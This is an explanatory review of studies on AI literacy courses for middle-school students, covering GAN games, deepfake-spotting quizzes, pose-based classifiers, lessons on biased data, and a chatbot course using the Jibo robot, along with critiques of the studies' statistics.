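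The course begins with classifiers, then moves on to programs that generate something new. In a game called GANs or Not, students guessed which of 14 photos, sounds and pieces of text AI had made, though it had made all 14. *Exploring Generative Models with Middle School Students* (Ali, DiPaola and colleagues, 2021) found that students tended to suspect the artistic examples and to take the realistic photos as genuine, a mistake that people rely on when they make fake photos to deceive others.

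A GAN has a generator network that makes the media and a discriminator network that judges it. Ali and DiPaola explained the two roles with a story about an art teacher (the discriminator) who asks a student (the generator) to paint a Picasso. The teacher has seen many Picassos, but the student has never seen one, so the first attempt is more or less random. The teacher asks for more colour or fewer circles, and the student tries again, until the teacher can't tell the painting from a real Picasso.

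Students then acted as the two networks in a game that Everyday AI's *2.2 How do GANs Work?* credits to DiPaola and Ali. The generator team filled in seven to nine squares on a six-by-six grid. The discriminator team had a set of simple pixel faces, which the generators could not see, and decided whether the new picture belonged with those faces. If it did not, the discriminators marked two good squares in green and two bad ones in red, and the generators tried again.

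Ali and colleagues ran the game in four workshops with 72 students. It took about 15 minutes and an average of 5.25 rounds. One student on the generator side thought the picture might be a heart, and another suggested two dots near the top could be eyes. Three of the four teams got a picture accepted, and the fourth game ended early. None of the final pictures exactly matched a face in the set, so students could see how a GAN makes something new that still resembles its training data.

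Both the story and the game leave out the discriminator's learning. In a real GAN, the discriminator gets better at catching fakes while the generator gets better at making them, but the art teacher knows Picasso's work from the start. A real discriminator also gives a probability instead of red and green squares.

In the 2020 trial, 11 of the 38 Creative AI students marked three statements about GANs as true or false before and after the course:

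| Statement | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| The generator and discriminator are both neural networks | 7 | 8 |
| They compete with each other | 2 | 4 |
| The discriminator gives the generator feedback | 5 | 8 |

Most students still missed the competition between the networks. The art teacher may be part of the reason, since someone who gives useful feedback seems more like a helper than an opponent. All three statements on the test were true, so a student who ticked "true" every time would have got full marks.

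A multiple-choice question was a better test because students had to apply the process to a new example. It described a GAN learning to make pictures of clouds, whose discriminator has just failed to classify one as a cloud, and asked what happens next. The correct answer was that the generator uses the feedback to make a new picture. Of the 17 students who answered, seven (41.2%) chose this before the course and 12 (70.6%) after it. This is the best sign that the game worked, although fewer than half the class answered.

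Students also had 10 minutes to try up to four online tools. One displayed portraits of people who do not exist and another showed an artificial newsreader. Sketch RNN continued a user's drawing, and AI Duet added notes to a tune played on a keyboard. Of 58 responses, 65% correctly identified what the generator was making and 61% identified the data behind the discriminator's decisions. In the larger group of 72 students, answers about the data were right 78.3% of the time for the portraits but only 42.9% for AI Duet, where students often confused the notes they had just played with the music the program had learned from.

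Some of the trouble came from the questions. Sketch RNN is a recurrent neural network that continues a drawing stroke by stroke, so it has no discriminator to ask about. Ali and colleagues also counted students as wrong for thinking that the tool predicts what the user will do next, which is close to what it does.

Students then listed good and bad uses for each tool. They found more benefits, such as helping artists, in the drawing and music tools and more harms in the tools that showed people. Fifteen of the 23 responses about the portraits mentioned deception. Williams and colleagues report 79 benefits and 60 harms in their results but 100 and 85 in their discussion. The second pair matches the count Ali and her co-authors published for all 72 students, so it was probably carried over from the earlier paper by mistake. The first pair supposedly comes from 58 students, but only 38 took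 the course. The researchers must have meant 58 responses, since students could answer for more than one tool.

For the final project, 33 students made illustrated stories with a text generator and an image generator. One girl drew a snake, restyled it as a lollipop and had the text generator continue the opening "It's sunny out today" in the style of the novel *Life of Pi*. Fourteen students chose Dr. Seuss, the most popular style. The researchers watched how students worked and did not grade the stories. Most students in the larger group found the generated text random or nonsensical, though they would be less likely to say so of today's chatbots.

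### Spotting deepfakes

Creative AI also covered deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos, often of real people. Students took a quiz on which examples were fake, learned techniques for spotting fakes and took the same quiz again. The average score was 53.44 before the lesson and 53.55 after (p = 0.98). In the larger group, it went from 51.25 to 54.89. Neither change was statistically significant. The researchers marked students' reasons as well as their answers, so a score near 50 does not necessarily mean they were guessing.

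The second quiz reused the same examples, which should have made it easier, if anything. One 12-year-old wrote that she had learned how to recognise a deepfake, but that the exercise was really hard because AI videos "can be very convincing". The instructors used the class's difficulty to start a discussion of misinformation, and on the last day students played a game about how it spreads through social networks. Failing the quiz twice at least gives a student a good reason to check where a video came from instead of judging it by how it looks.

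Researchers surveyed students in Years 7 to 10 at an Australian workshop to measure changes in what they knew about AI, how they understood its ethics and whether they wanted a career in science or technology. Students can improve on all of these without getting better at recognising fakes, so the results don't support the headline of Quantum Zeitgeist's *AI Workshops Boost Teens’ Ability to Spot Fake Videos and Images*. The survey is more useful as evidence of how common deepfakes have become among teenagers. Before the workshop, 82.4% of the students had seen one, 18.5% had shared one and 7.3% had made one.

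Since 2020, diffusion models have largely replaced GANs in popular image generators. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, and makes a new picture by starting with random noise and removing it a little at a time. It needs no discriminator, so the art-teacher story does not describe how it works. Day of AI's *How Do Machines Create?*, a two-hour unit for middle school students, includes activities on both methods. Advice on spotting fakes may go out of date even faster than the lesson on GANs, because the visible mistakes that identify one generator's pictures as fake may be missing from the next one's.

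### Dancing with AI

Dancing with AI uses movement to introduce machine learning. On the first day, students try projects that respond to their bodies. They also play charades, working out which features make a movement recognisable. Later, they build their own projects with PoseBlocks, extra blocks for Scratch that track the face, hands and body through a webcam. One block can attach a cartoon character to a student's nose, and another can make it speak when the student smiles.

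In *PoseBlocks*, Jordan, Devasia and colleagues describe how they adapted the tools for students who had slow computers or did not want to appear on camera. These students could use video clips in which the team had already tracked the movements. One student used the clips in a way the researchers had not planned, making one play when the student smiled so that the program then reacted to the faces in the video. Students with iPads had a harder time because Teachable Machine's training page would not load. Some joined in by controlling an instructor's computer over the video call.

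On the second day, students compared two kinds of classifier in Teachable Machine. An image model can use anything in the picture, including colours and the background. A pose model finds the positions of a person's joints and classifies only those, so it can't tell an apple from a banana. If a student wears a red shirt in every example of raised arms and a blue one in every example of lowered arms, the image model may learn to tell the shirts apart, while the pose model has to use the positions of the arms.

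Pose models also have a privacy advantage. Joint positions show how someone is standing but not what their face or bedroom looks like, so a program that stores only those positions keeps much less information about the person. The program still needs the camera picture to find the joints, but PoseBlocks, like Teachable Machine, keeps that picture on the student's own computer.

Ten students completed a worksheet on the differences. Five noticed that pose models focus on joints, and two noticed that they ignore the background. Two wrongly thought a person had to hold still while training a pose model. The common themes that Williams and colleagues found in the answers did not include privacy.

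#### Questions about biased data

The instructors introduced biased data by asking how a classifier trained on large white marshmallows would handle small pink ones. Students then answered multiple-choice questions about three other cases:

- A program recognises red apples but rejects yellow and green ones. All 18 students said that its training data contained only red apples.
- A program labels men as doctors and women as nurses. Of 18 students, 17 blamed a shortage of female doctors or male nurses in the data.
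- A factory worker who prefers green M&Ms labels sweets as "yummy" or "not yummy". All 14 students expected the data to favour green.

These scores are impressive, but the marshmallow example had just shown students what to look for. They did less well when they had to explain something in their own words. When asked how to improve the apple data, 12 of 17 gave a suitable answer, such as adding apples of other colours. Four wanted more data but didn't say what kind, and adding more red apples would not help. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics in Artificial Intelligence Education*, report that a student in a related course also concluded that a larger dataset makes for better AI.

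The hardest question was what the sweet-sorting program would do with a new pink M&M. Nine of 14 students correctly predicted "not yummy", because the program had learned to favour green or because pink looks more like the red sweets it had seen. Two thought it would be yummy because it was still an M&M. Three thought the program would not have enough information to decide, but an ordinary classifier has to assign one of its labels, even to an unfamiliar sweet.

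Students also explained why the program for doctors and nurses might be harmful. Six called it sexist and one called it offensive, while two said only that it was inaccurate. Another two noted that its bias could be hidden in a larger system, such as a robot that treats women differently without explaining why.

#### Projects

Jordan and his co-authors taught the course to 46 students in three workshops. Of the 34 who took part in the research, 21 finished the week, and the 2022 paper covers those 21. Thirteen of them submitted at least part of a project, and 10 submitted or demonstrated a finished one. One student trained a classifier on about 100 pictures of each letter that a younger brother found difficult, so the computer could read the letters aloud to him. Another made a game in which players feed an astronaut with fruit attached to their fingertips.

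The researchers scored the projects much as they did in How to Train Your Robot. Seven of 10 programs and four of five trained models met expectations. Projects that helped other people got higher marks, and games without AI got lower ones. The lower marks seem a little harsh in a course meant to attract students who like dancing and video games.

Only eight students completed an ethical matrix. Several copied values from the example they were given, and most did not list the four values the instructors asked for. Six of nine students still met expectations for values because the scoring guide required only three. The stakeholder scores cannot be interpreted exactly because the paper lists nine scores for seven students.

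The best example of a student using the matrix came from a 12-year-old whose program judged face masks during the pandemic. His matrix listed ease of use and the safety of others, and he realised that a health worker and a member of the public might rank them differently. His design therefore rated the same mask "Best" or "Good" depending on who would wear it. The students had practised using a matrix only once, and Williams and her co-authors suggested that more of them might manage this if they filled one in for each small project earlier in the week.

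### AI for Wellbeing

*Dr. R.O. Bott Will See You Now* (Williams, Alghowinem and Breazeal, 2024) describes a five-day online course on chatbots and how they might improve people's health and happiness. The course tested Impact.AI, the framework from Williams's doctoral thesis. Students worked with Jibo, a social robot for the home that can chat, play music and tell jokes or facts. The team mailed robots to the students and also provided an on-screen version.

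Students programmed Jibo in the RAISE AI Playground. According to MIT Media Lab's *ai blocks*, the Playground combines PoseBlocks, the text classifier from How to Train Your Robot and several robots. Students made Jibo respond to commands by writing rules and by training a classifier on example phrases. They also tested text classifiers for bias. LevelUp checked their programs, and Sparki helped them come up with project ideas.

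To teach ethics, the course replaced the matrix with design justice, an approach that prioritizes the people a technology is most likely to harm. Building on an activity by Payne, Williams reduced design justice to three questions about any design: who took part in making it, who benefited and who was harmed. Students first used the questions to write rules for their own class, then applied the questions to their projects.

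#### Who took part and what they learned

Of the course's 26 students and eight teachers, 23 students and five teachers joined the study. The students were 10 to 15 years old, with an average age of 11.8. Thirteen were Asian American or Pacific Islander and six were Black, and 13 spoke another language at home as well as English. They had applied to a free summer programme, and all but one said they already knew something about programming.

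Seventeen students took a short multiple-choice test before the course and 11 took it afterwards. The average score rose from 61% to 71%, but a difference this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29). Williams and colleagues could not match students' first and second tests, so the average might also have risen because weaker students skipped the second one. Scores rose most on machine learning, from 32% to 64%, and chatbots, from 37% to 60%. The reported average of 61% before the course does not match the scores on the four individual questions, which average 50%, so either some questions counted for more than others or one of the numbers is wrong.

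Students became significantly more confident that they could use AI for social good, analyse its ethical consequences and present their work. The median rating for each rose from 2 to 3. These ratings measure how capable students felt, and their projects were less encouraging. Of the 17 students who submitted the ethics part, only 11 named at least one relevant stakeholder. In How to Train Your Robot, all 20 students who submitted a list had named three. The worksheets were different, but the new method did not obviously make stakeholders easier to identify.

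Students designed 20 projects, including several versions of Baymax, the healthcare robot from the film *Big Hero 6*. Eight were about medicine and six about mental health, where bad advice could do serious harm. Only 10 students filled in the section on good and bad effects, and eight of them identified a possible harm. One 13-year-old who spoke English and Twi turned Jibo into a translator so that a woman who did not speak English could describe her symptoms to a doctor. All 11 submitted programs worked, though five closely followed the examples students had been given.

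The researchers also compared students they classed as underrepresented in technology (women, Black students and biracial students) with the rest of the group. None of the underrepresented students agreed before the course that they could rely on their AI skills, and only one did afterwards, while all the other students agreed at the start. The underrepresented students' sense of belonging in AI seemed to improve more, with half feeling they belonged before the course and all but two afterwards. The group was small and the before and after answers weren't matched, so these changes only hint at what the course might do for confidence.

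#### What had changed since 2020

The wellbeing study fixed some weaknesses of the 2020 trials. Students answered the same questions before and after the course, whereas How to Train Your Robot had tested students only after its lessons. The questions drew on tests and surveys from other AI courses, and one of the two people who scored the projects was not an author of the paper. The researchers also reported students' race, which they had left out in 2020. Students practised the ethics method on a familiar problem before using it in a project.

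Students still had only 10 hours, and the researchers thought this might explain why so many programs resembled the examples. All five teachers said they knew more about AI by the end of the week, and most planned to teach it differently, especially by discussing design justice. But when asked how to improve the course, they wanted more time for students to practise, which teachers had also requested in 2020.
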